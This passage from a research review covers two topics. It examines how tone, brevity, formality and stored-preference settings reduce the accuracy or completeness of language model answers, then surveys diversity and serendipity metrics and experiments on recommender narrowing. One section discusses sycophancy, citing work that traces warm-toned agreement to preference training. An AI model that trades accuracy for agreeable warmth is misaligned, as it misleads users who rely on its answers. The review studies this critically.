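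Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Berenstein (2025) added several in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* and found them better at debunking explicit false claims but no better at resisting leading questions and subtle false premises. As of December 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were little or no better than their predecessors at resisting hallucination, the invention of false content, which brevity had made worse in older models. Berenstein does not compare brief with neutral instructions for these models, so the size of the brevity effect in them is unknown.

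These results all concern errors. Phare does not show how much useful content a model leaves out when it answers an ordinary, non-trick question briefly, or whether it drops the least useful parts first.

### Formal tone, plain words and layout

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) mainly study omissions. They asked models 40 open questions, such as how to start investing in the stock market or how vaccines work, with and without one added instruction about style. A judge model then read both answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 10 on how thoroughly it covered the topic, which the researchers call comprehensiveness.

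The main experiments used deliberately odd instructions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", but others used instructions that a company or user might really give. One of these was to avoid exclamation marks and casual language and keep a strictly professional, formal tone. Responses became less comprehensive in both models tested, even though the instruction didn't require them to be shorter or simpler.

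| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Prose only, no lists | −16.8% | −18.4% |
| No opening pleasantry | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedged claims ("may", "might") | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Plain language for a general audience | −33.1% | −50.1% |

These are changes in a rating, so −20% means a fall such as 9 to 7.2 out of 10, not that a fifth of the facts disappeared. The answers also became shorter, by 17–34% with the formal tone. Surprisingly, when the researchers told Qwen not to begin with phrases such as "Certainly!", its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113.

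Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that some of the plain-language loss is intended, because the instruction asks the model to avoid jargon and complex sentences. Someone who wants a simple explanation of a compiler does not want every technical detail. But Qwen's answers shrank by two-thirds, more than the researchers would expect from simpler words alone. A plain-language answer that also covers much less would not serve a user who reads English as a second language well.

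Ten graduate-level evaluators compared answers written with and without the restrictions on punctuation, words and lists, without knowing which was which. Depending on the model, the restrictions lowered scores for coverage of key ideas by 14–41% and scores for correctness by 6–22%. The restricted answers lost more through omission than through error, so a study that counted only errors would have missed most of the damage. The evaluators did not rate the formal-tone answers.

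The measured loss also depends on how answers are scored. The restrictions seemed to lower the quality of Llama's answers by only 3.5% when a judge saw each answer alone, but comprehensiveness dropped by 23.4% when the judge saw both versions together. A user who sees one answer also has no other version to compare it with.

On a smaller set of eight questions, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the ordinary answers. This figure probably overstates the loss, because two ordinary answers to the same open question would also differ. When the researchers instructed a third model, Mistral-7B, to write without lists, its answers were about 5% longer than its ordinary ones and judges rated them nearly as comprehensive, yet they contained only 59% of the original claims. Presumably, other claims had replaced many of the missing ones. To measure a loss of range,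 researchers therefore also need a second ordinary answer, which shows how much content changes by chance.

The formal-tone result also rests on two small models from 2024. The more unusual restrictions reduced comprehensiveness in larger models too, by 35% in Llama-3.3-70B and 31% in GPT-4o-mini. Size alone evidently does not prevent the problem, but the 13–20% drop from a formal tone may not carry over to leading 2026 models.

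### Following a user's stated preferences

In a real product, a style setting often takes the form of a stored preference, such as "I like concise answers" or "I prefer practical examples". Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, tested whether models still answer correctly with such a preference in the prompt. Their framework, PERG, combines preferences with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and a test of common sense. Its main measure is the breakage rate:

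breakage rate = 1 − (questions answered correctly both with and without the preference ÷ questions answered correctly without it)

If a model gets 80 questions right without a preference and 76 of those right with one, its breakage rate is 1 − 76/80, or 5%. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the fourteen models, had roughly that rate. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B.

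A breakage rate can overstate the fall in accuracy, because it ignores questions that a model gets right only with the preference. Okite and colleagues also compared the sets of correct answers with and without the preference, and these differed by more than 8% even for the steadiest models. That figure would equal the breakage rate if the models had gained no correct answers, so they must have gained some as well as lost some. Some of the breakage also comes from the answer format. The models had to name a lettered option, and they did so less often when following a preference. Failing to name one counted as a wrong answer even if the reasoning was sound.

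The style a preference asks for may not be the main cause of broken answers. Llama-70B broke 5.6% of its answers when given relevant preferences and 5.5% when given irrelevant ones, about things like travel or shopping. For this model, adding any personal text to the prompt seems to break about as many answers as asking for a particular style.

On TruthfulQA, preferences for clarity and conciseness broke the fewest answers, and preferences for context or practical examples broke more. Brevity did harm in Phare, but the tasks differ. In PERG, the truth is always one of the listed options, so a concise model only has to choose it, while in Phare the model has to reject the question's premise without being prompted to. Okite and colleagues found no consistent pattern on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, though they saw cases in which a preference interrupted the reasoning a question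 needed.

A multiple-choice test also cannot detect omissions. The savings question has no single right answer, and a model could score perfectly on PERG while never mentioning the share fund in its answers about money.

### Which settings leak most

No study has compared all these settings on the same models and questions. Some results are error rates and others are ratings of thoroughness, so any ranking involves judgment. The ranking below gives weight to the size of each effect and how many models show it.

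| Rank | Setting | Effect on errors | Effect on omissions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shorter answers | Up to 20% less resistance to misinformation | Some loss is unavoidable; amount unmeasured | 17 models; 11 affected |
| 2 | Warmer tone | 5–9 points more by test; about 11 with a false belief | Unmeasured | 5 models; cause disputed |
| 3 | Plainer language | Unmeasured | Comprehensiveness down 33–50%, partly as intended | 2 small models |
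| 4 | No opening pleasantry | Unmeasured | Down 18–40% | 2 small models |
| 5 | Formal tone | Unmeasured | Down 13–20% | 2 small models |
| 6 | Prose instead of lists | Unmeasured separately | Down 3–18% | 4 models |
| 7 | Colder, more direct tone | From 3 points more to 13 points fewer | Unmeasured | 3 models |

Plain language might belong at the top of the ranking if its losses also appear in larger models. The ranking omits hedging because caveats are part of an answer's substance, so an instruction to hedge is a request to change the content. It also omits a model's inferences about a user's opinions, which can shift the model's stance even when nobody has asked for a different style.

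These experiments did not test several common settings, including humor, emoji and spoken answers, or combinations such as an answer that is warm, brief and plain at once. The language of the answer has been partly tested. Berenstein reports that models resist hallucination better in English than in French or Spanish, but the questions for each language came from different sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching language. Text size, spacing and color do not change the substance if software applies them after the model has finished writing.

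A designer who wants to keep the substance of answers the same therefore needs to check how tone and length settings affect the particular model in use before allowing users to change them.

### Whether better training would fix it

A defender of the presentation-only rule can reply that leakage is a flaw in how developers train models, and that a better-trained model could change its tone without changing its facts. Good evidence supports part of this reply. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues repeated their odd restrictions on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The effects were small and inconsistent: comprehensiveness fell by 8% in Llama and 11% in Mistral, and rose by 7% in Qwen. In the trained assistants built on the same models, it fell by 26%, 17% and 48% respectively. The researchers think assistant training ties good answers to a few familiar templates,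 and that a model gives a minimal answer when it cannot use them.

The models also seem able to follow the restriction without losing as much. When the researchers let a model answer freely and then rewrite its answer under the restriction, Llama kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it did both at once. Retention rose from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen. Length is only a rough measure of content, but Okite and colleagues found the same pattern for accuracy. Answering first and restyling afterwards cut Llama-70B's breakage rate from 5.6% to just over 1%.

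Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also looked inside the models. A simple formula applied to a model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, could explain 51–94% of the variation in answer length. They take this as a sign that the model commits to a short answer in advance. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiments, because only some of the prompts contained the restriction. A formula that merely detected the restriction would predict length well in exactly those models where restrictions shorten answers most.

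The link between warmth and agreement probably comes from the training on human preferences that Gârbacea criticizes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards, meaning high predicted approval. On this account, agreement results from the rewards, which developers could change. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether either approach would preserve both traits.

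Tone and substance may also be hard to separate. People soften hard truths to protect relationships, so the text that models learn from may link warmth with evasion even before preference training. Developers have known about sycophancy for years and might have fixed it by now if it were easy, but the results in *FIGS* show that the models of late 2026 still have trouble adjusting accuracy and empathy separately.

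An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take several recent models and train three copies of each on the same conversations. One copy would learn from a neutral paraphrase of the replies, one from warm rewrites, and one from warm rewrites with added examples of honest disagreement. The same model would do all the rewriting, and human readers would confirm that the two warm copies sounded equally warm. Each copy would then answer factual questions from users who are sad or mistaken. It would also answer open questions, like the one about savings, for which experts had already listed the useful options. Researchers would measure errors by counting wrong answers and omissions by useful-item recall. Each copy would answer every question at least twice to show how much its answers vary by chance.

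If the copy trained on honest disagreement matched the neutral one on both counts, the effect of warmth on substance would be fixable, and the presentation-only rule would be safer than it looks today. If every warm copy did worse, regardless of the mix of training examples, designers would have to treat warmth as a change of substance. Brevity needs a different standard because a sixty-word answer has to leave out some of what a three-hundred-word answer can include. Short answers should be judged by whether the model drops the least useful material first.

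## How diversity and serendipity are measured

A designer who wants to judge personalization by what it leaves out needs a measure that falls when a useful item is removed but not when clutter is. Researchers have been measuring recommender systems for more than twenty years, but few of their measures were designed for this. The existing measures score the variety within a list, the spread of recommendations across a catalogue, pleasant surprises, or the balance of voices in the news. Most would also work on the options in an assistant's answer.

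### Variety within a list

Intra-list diversity (ILD) is the average distance between the items in a list. For n items, where d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j:

ILD = sum of d(i, j) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of four has six. The formula does not define distance, and the choice of distance can reverse which of two lists scores as more diverse. For example, a news app could show List A, four articles that take different viewpoints on a rent cap, or List B, four articles on housing, schools, defense and health that all share one viewpoint. The distance between two articles is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If articles are matched by topic, all six pairs in List A have distance 0 and all six in List B have distance 1. Matching by viewpoint reverses these values.

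| Distance compares | ILD of list A | ILD of list B |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0/6 = 0 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Viewpoints | 6/6 = 1 | 0/6 = 0 |
| Both, averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A designer who measures topic diversity would reject list A as completely uniform, while one who measures viewpoint diversity would reject list B. Averaging the two diversity scores hides this difference between the lists.

In practice, most researchers measure neither. They usually compare the words in the articles, according to *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024). This probably favors list B, since four articles about a rent cap will all mention rents and landlords whatever they argue. Comparing words also barely distinguishes one system from another. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues calculated a word-based ILD for recommendations on Microsoft's news site MSN, four modern algorithms all scored between 0.98 and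 0.99. A list of the most popular articles scored 0.92, perhaps because many of them were about sport or lifestyle and shared a vocabulary.

Because ILD is an average, it can also stay the same when options are left out. In the savings example, suppose the six options are all of different kinds, so that every distance is 1. The full answer has an ILD of 1, and so do the answer without the two closed accounts and the answer without the share fund. Dropping an option that resembles the others would even raise the score. ILD therefore cannot be used to tell whether an omission saves the user effort or narrows what they see.

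### Variety for one user and across all users

ILD describes individual diversity, the variety in one person's list. Aggregate diversity is the variety in everyone's recommendations taken together. A common measure of it is catalogue coverage, for which Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give this formula:

catalogue coverage = different items recommended to at least one user ÷ items in the catalogue

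The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a system spreads its recommendations across items. It is 0 when every item is recommended equally often and approaches 1 when a few items account for all the recommendations.

Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose the news app has sixteen articles, one for each combination of four topics and four viewpoints, and four readers who each hold a different viewpoint. If the app gives everyone list A, each reader sees all four viewpoints on the rent cap, but the group sees only four articles. If it instead gives each reader a version of list B, with four topics from the viewpoint that reader already holds, the group sees all sixteen articles, but each reader sees only one viewpoint.

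| Measure | Everyone gets list A | Each reader gets one viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ILD by viewpoint, for each reader | 1 | 0 |
| Catalogue coverage | 4/16 = 25% | 16/16 = 100% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.75 | 0 |

Coverage and the Gini coefficient both give their best scores when each reader sees only one viewpoint, different from everyone else's, which is the situation Pariser feared. They are still useful for checking whether small publishers or sellers reach anyone. But *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), which presents software for testing news recommenders, reports that researchers frequently use the Gini coefficient, like ILD, as a proxy for diversity. A company that did the same could report rising diversity while its readers were in separate filter bubbles.

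Ge and colleagues also propose a version of coverage that ignores useless items:

weighted coverage = different items shown to someone who could use them ÷ different items that anyone could use

For a single user, weighted coverage is the same ratio as useful-item recall, so unlike ILD it falls when the share fund is left out but not when the closed accounts are. With several users, it can hide a loss. Suppose two people could each use a savings account and a share fund, and the system shows both options to one of them but only the savings account to the other. Weighted coverage is 2/2 because each option reached somebody, although the second person saw only half of what they could use. Averaging each user's recall describes this better, giving (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

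It is harder to decide which items would be useful to each person. Ge and colleagues suggest, as one option, counting every item that the recommender itself scores above some threshold. This makes the test circular. A system that wrongly predicts that someone would dislike a share fund would leave the fund out of both its recommendations and the list of useful items, and would still get a perfect score.

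### Useful surprises

Adding variety to a list of films does not help the user if the added films are bad. Researchers therefore also measure serendipity, which requires a recommendation to be both unexpected and valuable to the user. Ge and colleagues distinguish it from novelty and diversity with the example of a fan of action films. An action film the fan has never heard of is novel, but the fan might have found it without help. A comedy makes the list more diverse, but may not be surprising if fans of action films tend to like comedies. A documentary that the fan did not expect and then enjoyed is serendipitous.

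To decide what is unexpected, Ge and colleagues compare the list with the output of a primitive recommender, which in later work is often one that suggests the most popular items. An item is unexpected if the primitive recommender would not have suggested it. The user then judges whether each unexpected item is useful:

serendipity = useful unexpected items ÷ unexpected items

Suppose a system recommends ten films, six of which the primitive recommender would also have suggested. The user finds three of the four unexpected films useful, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

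The denominator is easy to get wrong because published descriptions of it conflict. Ge and colleagues define it as the number of unexpected items, but also describe the result as a share of the recommendation list, which would mean dividing by ten. A 2026 paper on a newer measure, SPADE, describes the same formula as the proportion of relevant items that are unexpected, which would mean dividing by the seven useful films.

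| Divide by | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected films | 3/4 = 0.75 | How often a surprise succeeds |
| All recommended films | 3/10 = 0.30 | How much of the list is a successful surprise |
| Useful films in the list | 3/7 = 0.43 | How much of the useful material goes beyond the primitive list |

The choice of denominator can change which system scores higher. A system that recommends nine popular films and one successful surprise scores 1.00 under the published formula, above the first system's 0.75. If the denominator is the whole list, it scores 0.10, below the first system's 0.30. The published formula measures the share of surprises that succeed, not how many there are, so a designer could improve the score by recommending fewer unexpected films. Dividing by the whole list is more informative about the range of recommendations.

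Neither version detects narrowing directly. If the primitive recommender is the assistant without user data, all five items in the savings answer that omits the share fund are also in the baseline, so none is unexpected and the published formula gives 0/0. A designer could instead count the useful baseline items missing from the personalized answer, which again amounts to useful-item recall.

Many later definitions require an item to be relevant, novel and unexpected. *What Is Serendipity?* (Binst, Michiels and Smets, 2025) reports that two literature reviews found this to be the most common definition, but researchers who share it still measure different things. Some count an item as unexpected if it is absent from a primitive recommender's list, others if it is unlike the user's past choices or is unpopular. Binst and colleagues also point out a conflict within the definition, because researchers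 typically treat an item as relevant if it resembles the user's profile and as unexpected if it differs from that profile.

An unusual alternative from 2010 measures the time between when the system recommended an item and when the user would have found it unaided. This comes closest to measuring saved effort, but it requires dated records of what people discover without recommendations, and few companies have these.

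### Escaping popularity and similarity

In *SPADE* (September 2026), Vente, Peirsman and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for both popularity and similarity. They argue that measures based on only one of these give high scores to the wrong items. A blockbuster can score well on distance from the user's history just because this user has not seen it. If only popularity is measured, an obscure film by the user's favorite director scores well even though the user could easily have predicted it.

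SPADE gives every item two coordinates for each user. Popularity is the number of people who used the item divided by the number who used the most popular item. Similarity depends on how often the same people use two items:

similarity of items i and j = log[(n_ij + 1) ÷ (n_i × n_j ÷ n + 1)], or 0 if this is negative

Here n is the number of users, n_i and n_j are the numbers who used each item, and n_ij is the number who used both. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people watched one film and 200 watched another. If their tastes were unrelated, about 100 × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2 people would have watched both. If 29 did, the similarity is log((29 + 1)/(2 + 1)) = log 10, or about 2.3. The method adds up a candidate item's similarity to each item in the user's history, then rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

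Vente and colleagues measure serendipity by first finding the items for which no other item is both more popular and more similar. They treat these items, which form a boundary called a Pareto front, as the least serendipitous choices. An item's score is its distance from the nearest point on the front. For example, if an item has popularity 0.1 and similarity 0.3, and the nearest item on the front has popularity 0.4 and similarity 0.7, the first item scores √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A recommendation counts only if records hidden from the algorithm show that the user chose the item.

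Vente and colleagues tested five algorithms on five datasets covering films, news and research papers. Random recommendations scored very low on SPADE, as they should. On an older measure they call Primitivity, random recommendations scored highest of the five algorithms on the news data. However, their version of Primitivity counts any departure from the popular items, useful or not. Ge and colleagues' formula requires the unexpected items to be useful, so random recommendations would also have scored close to zero on it.

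The results also raise doubts about how much SPADE measures beyond accuracy. On all five datasets, it ranks the five algorithms in the same order as NDCG, a standard accuracy score that is higher when correct items are nearer the top. This is likely because users with no correct recommendation count as zero. Suppose one system makes a correct recommendation to half its users, at an average distance of 0.2, and another to a tenth of its users, at an average distance of 0.6. The second system's correct recommendations are much less obvious, but it scores 0.06 and the first scores 0.10. Reporting the success rate and the average distance separately would show whether an accurate system also recommends less obvious items.

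Another problem is that past choices do not show whether an item surprised the user. One of the paper's examples of serendipity is *Retroactive*, a little-known science-fiction film from 1997, chosen by a user who mostly watched drama, crime and thrillers, but the records show only that the user watched it. Past choices also cannot show the value of something the user never came across. If a person has never heard of share funds, no share fund will appear in their past choices, and SPADE does not penalize a system that never mentions one.

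### What users report

All these scores rest on researchers' assumptions about what people find surprising. To learn what users themselves mean by serendipity, Binst and colleagues interviewed 17 people in Belgium in 2024 about discoveries they had made on services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix. They concluded that serendipity has three parts: the encounter feels fortuitous, the content feels refreshing, and the experience is enriching, meaning that the user gains something from it.

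Binst and colleagues describe both taste-broadening and taste-deepening serendipity. In an example of the first, a participant bought moccasin-style shoes, which he would not normally have considered, and came to like them. In an example of the second, a participant used Spotify to discover a new-wave band from Belarus, in a genre close to what he already enjoyed, and ended up going to a festival every year. SPADE would probably give the band a low score, because an obscure item that closely matches someone's history lies near the front. A designer who maximized SPADE could therefore remove recommendations that users value a great deal.

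In October 2026, Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, turned this framework into a questionnaire with fourteen scales. Most statements complete the phrase "I encountered", and people answer on a five-point range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For example:

- "something different from the type of content I normally consume" (unusual)
- "something that sparked my interest" (intriguing)
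- "something unexpected" (unexpected)

Researchers use only the scales that fit the kind of serendipity they are studying. A scale counts as met if the person at least somewhat agrees with any one of its positive statements. For taste-broadening serendipity, the content must be unusual and intriguing and meet at least one of the four fortuitous scales.

Binst and Smets developed the wording by interviewing 27 people in three rounds of nine. Participants used a familiar app and then explained aloud how they understood each statement. This exposed problems with the wording. For example, one statement was about content that might have a negative impact on participants' lives. People included bad news that was useful to know, so Binst and Smets removed the statement. They sought people of different ages, backgrounds and levels of English, but 16 of the 27 had a master's degree or a doctorate.

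Binst and Smets describe the questionnaire as validated, but the interviews show only that most participants understood the final statements as intended. They do not show whether a person would give similar answers a week later, or whether people who score high go on to explore more. The scoring also seems lenient, because agreeing with one of the ten positive statements in the fortuitous scales is enough. Almost anyone scrolling through a feed could agree that they encountered something they had not specifically searched for.

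Few researchers have checked their formulas against users' answers. The main attempt, *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), compared several formulas with feedback from more than 10,000 users. Formulas based on a user's profile did better than those based on popularity, especially when they compared the content of items. But they seem to have been only slightly better, and still weak, since Binst and Smets report that the correlations with users' answers were small and largely nonsignificant. With 10,000 answers, a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, so if Chen and colleagues used the whole sample, many of their formulas were almost unrelated to what people felt.

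The question may be partly at fault, because it asked only whether the item was "a pleasant surprise". The shoes and the band would both qualify, but a formula that gives higher scores to items unlike the user's past choices should predict only the shoes. Binst and Smets suggest testing each formula against the scales that match it. They would compare the formula from Ge and colleagues with answers about useful and difficult-to-find items, and formulas based on distance from a user's profile with answers about unusual and intriguing ones.

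An experiment with 57 people suggests that formulas can also miss indirect effects. Oku (2026), in *RecField*, asked participants to arrange films into collections, with or without recommendations. Those who had recommendations rated the films they picked as favorites higher for broadening their preferences, but not for novelty or unexpectedness. Only 14% of the favorites they rated came directly from the recommendation lists, and the difference in ratings was about as large for the rest of their favorites. The recommendations may have prompted people to explore further. A measure that counts only accepted recommendations, as SPADE does, would miss most of that benefit.

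People answering questionnaires like these can report what they encountered, but not the useful items the system never showed them. The questionnaires are therefore better at detecting when a system widens the range of what people see than when it narrows it.

### Measures tied to democratic aims

News researchers have tried to build measures from the purposes that variety is supposed to serve. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five, drawing on Helberger's models of democracy, and RADio puts them on a common scale. Each compares the recommendations with something else:

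- **Calibration** compares their topics or reading difficulty with the user's reading history.
- **Fragmentation** compares the news events in one user's list with those in another's.
- **Activation** compares how emotional the articles are with how emotional the available articles are.
- **Representation** compares their viewpoints with the viewpoints in the available articles.
- **Alternative voices** compares how often people from minority groups appear in them with how often they appear in the available articles.

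For each comparison, let Q be the shares of each category in the recommendations and P the shares in the comparison set. With M = (P + Q)/2, the score is:

score = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

A measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the category shares of two sets. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no category in common.

If the site publishes equal numbers of articles from each of the four viewpoints, list A from the earlier four-article example has a representation score of 0, because it has one article from each. List B has only one viewpoint and scores 0.74. People read the top of a list more than the bottom, so RADio can also divide each article's weight by its position. The first article in list A then has 48% of the total weight and the last only 12%, which raises the list's score from 0 to 0.23.

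Unlike ILD, this score reflects which viewpoint is missing and how prominent the others are. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) states that neither end of the scale is inherently better. A score of 0.74 would be a failure for an editor who wants equal debate, but could be a success for one who wants to promote a rarely heard viewpoint. *D-RDW* (2025) deals with this by setting target values in advance and ranking algorithms by how close they come to those targets.

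Calibration is the least helpful of the five measures for distinguishing saved effort from narrowed range. A feed that saves a reader time by sticking to their interests and a feed that confines them to those interests both score close to 0. Representation is more helpful because its score reflects a missing viewpoint even if the reader would not have noticed the gap. But the score depends on the pool of articles, so if a site never publishes a certain view, leaving it out of the feed doesn't affect the score. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing the feed with competitors' articles or official figures, such as the distribution of parties in government.

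### Labelling viewpoints

A representation score also requires a person or software to label the viewpoint of every article. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues applied RADio to MSN News, they used the politicians and parties an article mentioned as a stand-in for its viewpoint. An article attacking a party and one praising it would therefore count as having the same viewpoint. To find minority voices, the software checked whether each person named in an article had a Wikipedia page and counted those without one as a minority. This rule excludes famous members of minority groups and includes unknown members of the majority. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this approach "largely oversimplified" and say they had no correct labels to check their software against.

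In their results, the measures that needed only simple data, such as topics, produced clear differences between algorithms, and those that needed complicated labels did not. On representation, the four modern algorithms scored between 0.12 and 0.14, and random recommendations scored 0.26. The random score is odd because a random selection should on average resemble the articles it comes from. Short lists will differ from the supply by chance, but that applies to all the algorithms. The lower scores are hard to interpret until someone explains the gap.

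Even with perfect labels, diversity scores would depend on how categories are compared and how narrow they are. RADio treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right one. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues switched from broad topics, such as sport, to narrower ones, such as baseball, the average calibration score rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, although the recommendations were the same.

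More recent work measures diversity using features that are easier to label. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) applies RADio to media frames, the angles from which articles present an issue, such as its cost or its fairness. Frames are more informative about an article than the names in it, but they are not viewpoints, since two articles can both discuss what a rent cap would cost and reach opposite conclusions.

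### How to find out whether a measure works

The most direct test of a measure of range would have people read short explanations of a broad set of options, including ones a personalized system would have hidden, and mark those they could use. Researchers would then make two shorter versions of each person's list, one with only unusable options removed and the other with the same number of usable options removed. A good measure of range would hold steady for the first version and fall for the second. Researchers would measure the effort each version saved separately, for example by timing how long people take to decide.

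This would largely answer the question for savings accounts or films, where people can judge their own needs reasonably well. Some people would still change their minds later, as the buyer of the moccasins did, so researchers would have to ask again after a few months. Asking twice would also show how consistent people's answers are, and that consistency limits how well any formula could predict them.

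Serendipity formulas need the matched tests that Binst and Smets propose, using items that real systems recommended and answers that people gave soon afterwards. If a formula still barely correlates with people's experience of serendipity, designers should stop using it as evidence that users are discovering anything.

For news, the first step is to have readers with different politics label the same articles. If they mostly agree, researchers can check software against their labels. If conservative and progressive readers disagree about which articles represent opposing views, no single representation score will be accurate for both. A news organization would then have to publish the labels with the score so that readers could dispute them.

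## Whether personalized recommendations narrow what people see

Some experiments on real platforms have found that personalized recommendations narrow the range of what people see, while others have found that they widen it or barely change it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers have compared personalization with different alternatives and measured different kinds of range. A 2019 experiment at the streaming service Spotify, for example, supports opposite conclusions depending on who is counted.

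### The Spotify podcast experiment

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries over two weeks. None had played or followed a podcast on Spotify before. The app's home screen showed each user a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try". For just under half of the users, a neural network chose the podcasts using the person's music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their age group, gender and country.

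| Measure | Effect of the personalized row |
|---|---|
| Podcasts played per user | +28.9% |
| Users who played at least one podcast | +36.3% |
| Variety per person, listeners only | −11.5% |
| Variety per person, all users | +21.2% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |

Variety here is the Shannon entropy of a person's listening across Spotify's 13 podcast categories. It is 0 when all the listening is in one category and rises as the listening spreads more evenly over several.

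The personalized row probably saved people effort, since more of them found something they wanted to play, although Holtz and colleagues did not measure how long people searched. The two figures for variety differ because people who played nothing count as zero in the figure for all users, and the personalized row turned many of them into listeners.

The figure for listeners alone is not a clean comparison either, because someone who would try a podcast only if it matched their taste counts as a listener in the personalized group but not in the other. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either row. Their entropy fell by 0.07, about as much as the raw difference between the groups, and they played slightly fewer podcasts. The extra listening thus came largely from people who would not otherwise have played a podcast. Those who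 would have listened anyway ended up with a narrower mix, though they may have found the podcasts faster or liked them more.

Part of the measured narrowing may come from the category labels. A podcast can have several labels, and Holtz and colleagues split each play among them, so playing one podcast with four labels counts as more varied than playing two podcasts labeled only as comedy. They could not tell how much of the narrowing came from people playing podcasts with fewer labels. Categories also don't show whether anyone lost something useful, since a listener with no interest in sport loses nothing when a popular sports podcast disappears from the row.

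The effect extended slightly beyond the row. Among people who played podcasts from other parts of the app, such as the search page, the variety of those plays was 3.3% lower in the personalized group. The differences faded quickly after the experiment ended, but that is little evidence of what years of personalized suggestions would do, because the exposure was short and Spotify gave everyone the personalized row in late May.

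### What researchers compare personalization with

The same recommender can look narrow or broad depending on what it is compared with. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model from the viewing of two million U.S. Netflix users, who could choose among about 7,000 titles. They then simulated what people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one.

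| Replacement | Change in viewing | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| A personalized method typical of 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Concentration rises when a few titles account for more of everyone's viewing. Netflix's recommender narrows viewing slightly compared with random suggestions, but broadens it a great deal compared with a popularity list. Older studies of deployed systems are a poor guide to current ones, as the last row shows. The 2015 method was personalized, yet it concentrated viewing almost as much as showing everyone the same hits. Zielnicki and colleagues used a plain, untuned version of that method, so Netflix's real system at the time may have concentrated viewing less.

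These results are simulated. The model's predictions matched a real experiment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, but in that experiment Netflix just increased how often it showed some kinds of titles, which is a much smaller change than replacing the whole recommender.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a Netflix experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the existing recommender, while the other received every improvement engineers released during that time. The improvements reduced the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and of viewing by 1.2%. People watched 0.37% more hours and 1.2% more different titles. Moderately popular titles gained at the expense of the biggest hits, while the least popular half of the catalogue barely changed.

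All six researchers worked for Netflix during the project, and only people working for the company could run such an experiment. The experiment's main limitation is that both groups had personalized recommendations, so it shows the effect of better personalization, not of personalization itself. Counting titles is also a poor measure of range, since the extra titles may all be in a genre the person already watched.

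News sites have a different natural baseline, the human editor's choice of articles. In an experiment at a large German news outlet from December 2017 to April 2018, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), in *The Editor vs. The Algorithm*, found that personalized recommendations reduced the diversity of what people read. Readers with more extreme political views also used the recommendations more. Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do Not Blame It on the Algorithm*, simulated several recommenders on articles from a Dutch newspaper and found the resulting lists about as diverse as the editors' choices. The findings are compatible because Möller and colleagues measured what the lists contained, while Claussen and colleagues measured what people read.

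For social networks, researchers usually compare the personalized feed with a chronological one. The chronological feed contains only accounts the user already follows, but earlier recommendations may have led the user to some of them, so it may not be a neutral baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The algorithmic feed promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organizations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists and continued to follow them after switching it off, so their chronological feeds still included accounts the algorithm had led them to.

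A chronological feed can also be broader in one respect and narrower in another. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a switch to chronological order in which users see only accounts whose posts they have shared before. In the simulation, users shared 1.5 fewer posts on average and spread their attention more evenly over these accounts, but they could not discover new ones.

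### One person's range and the whole population's

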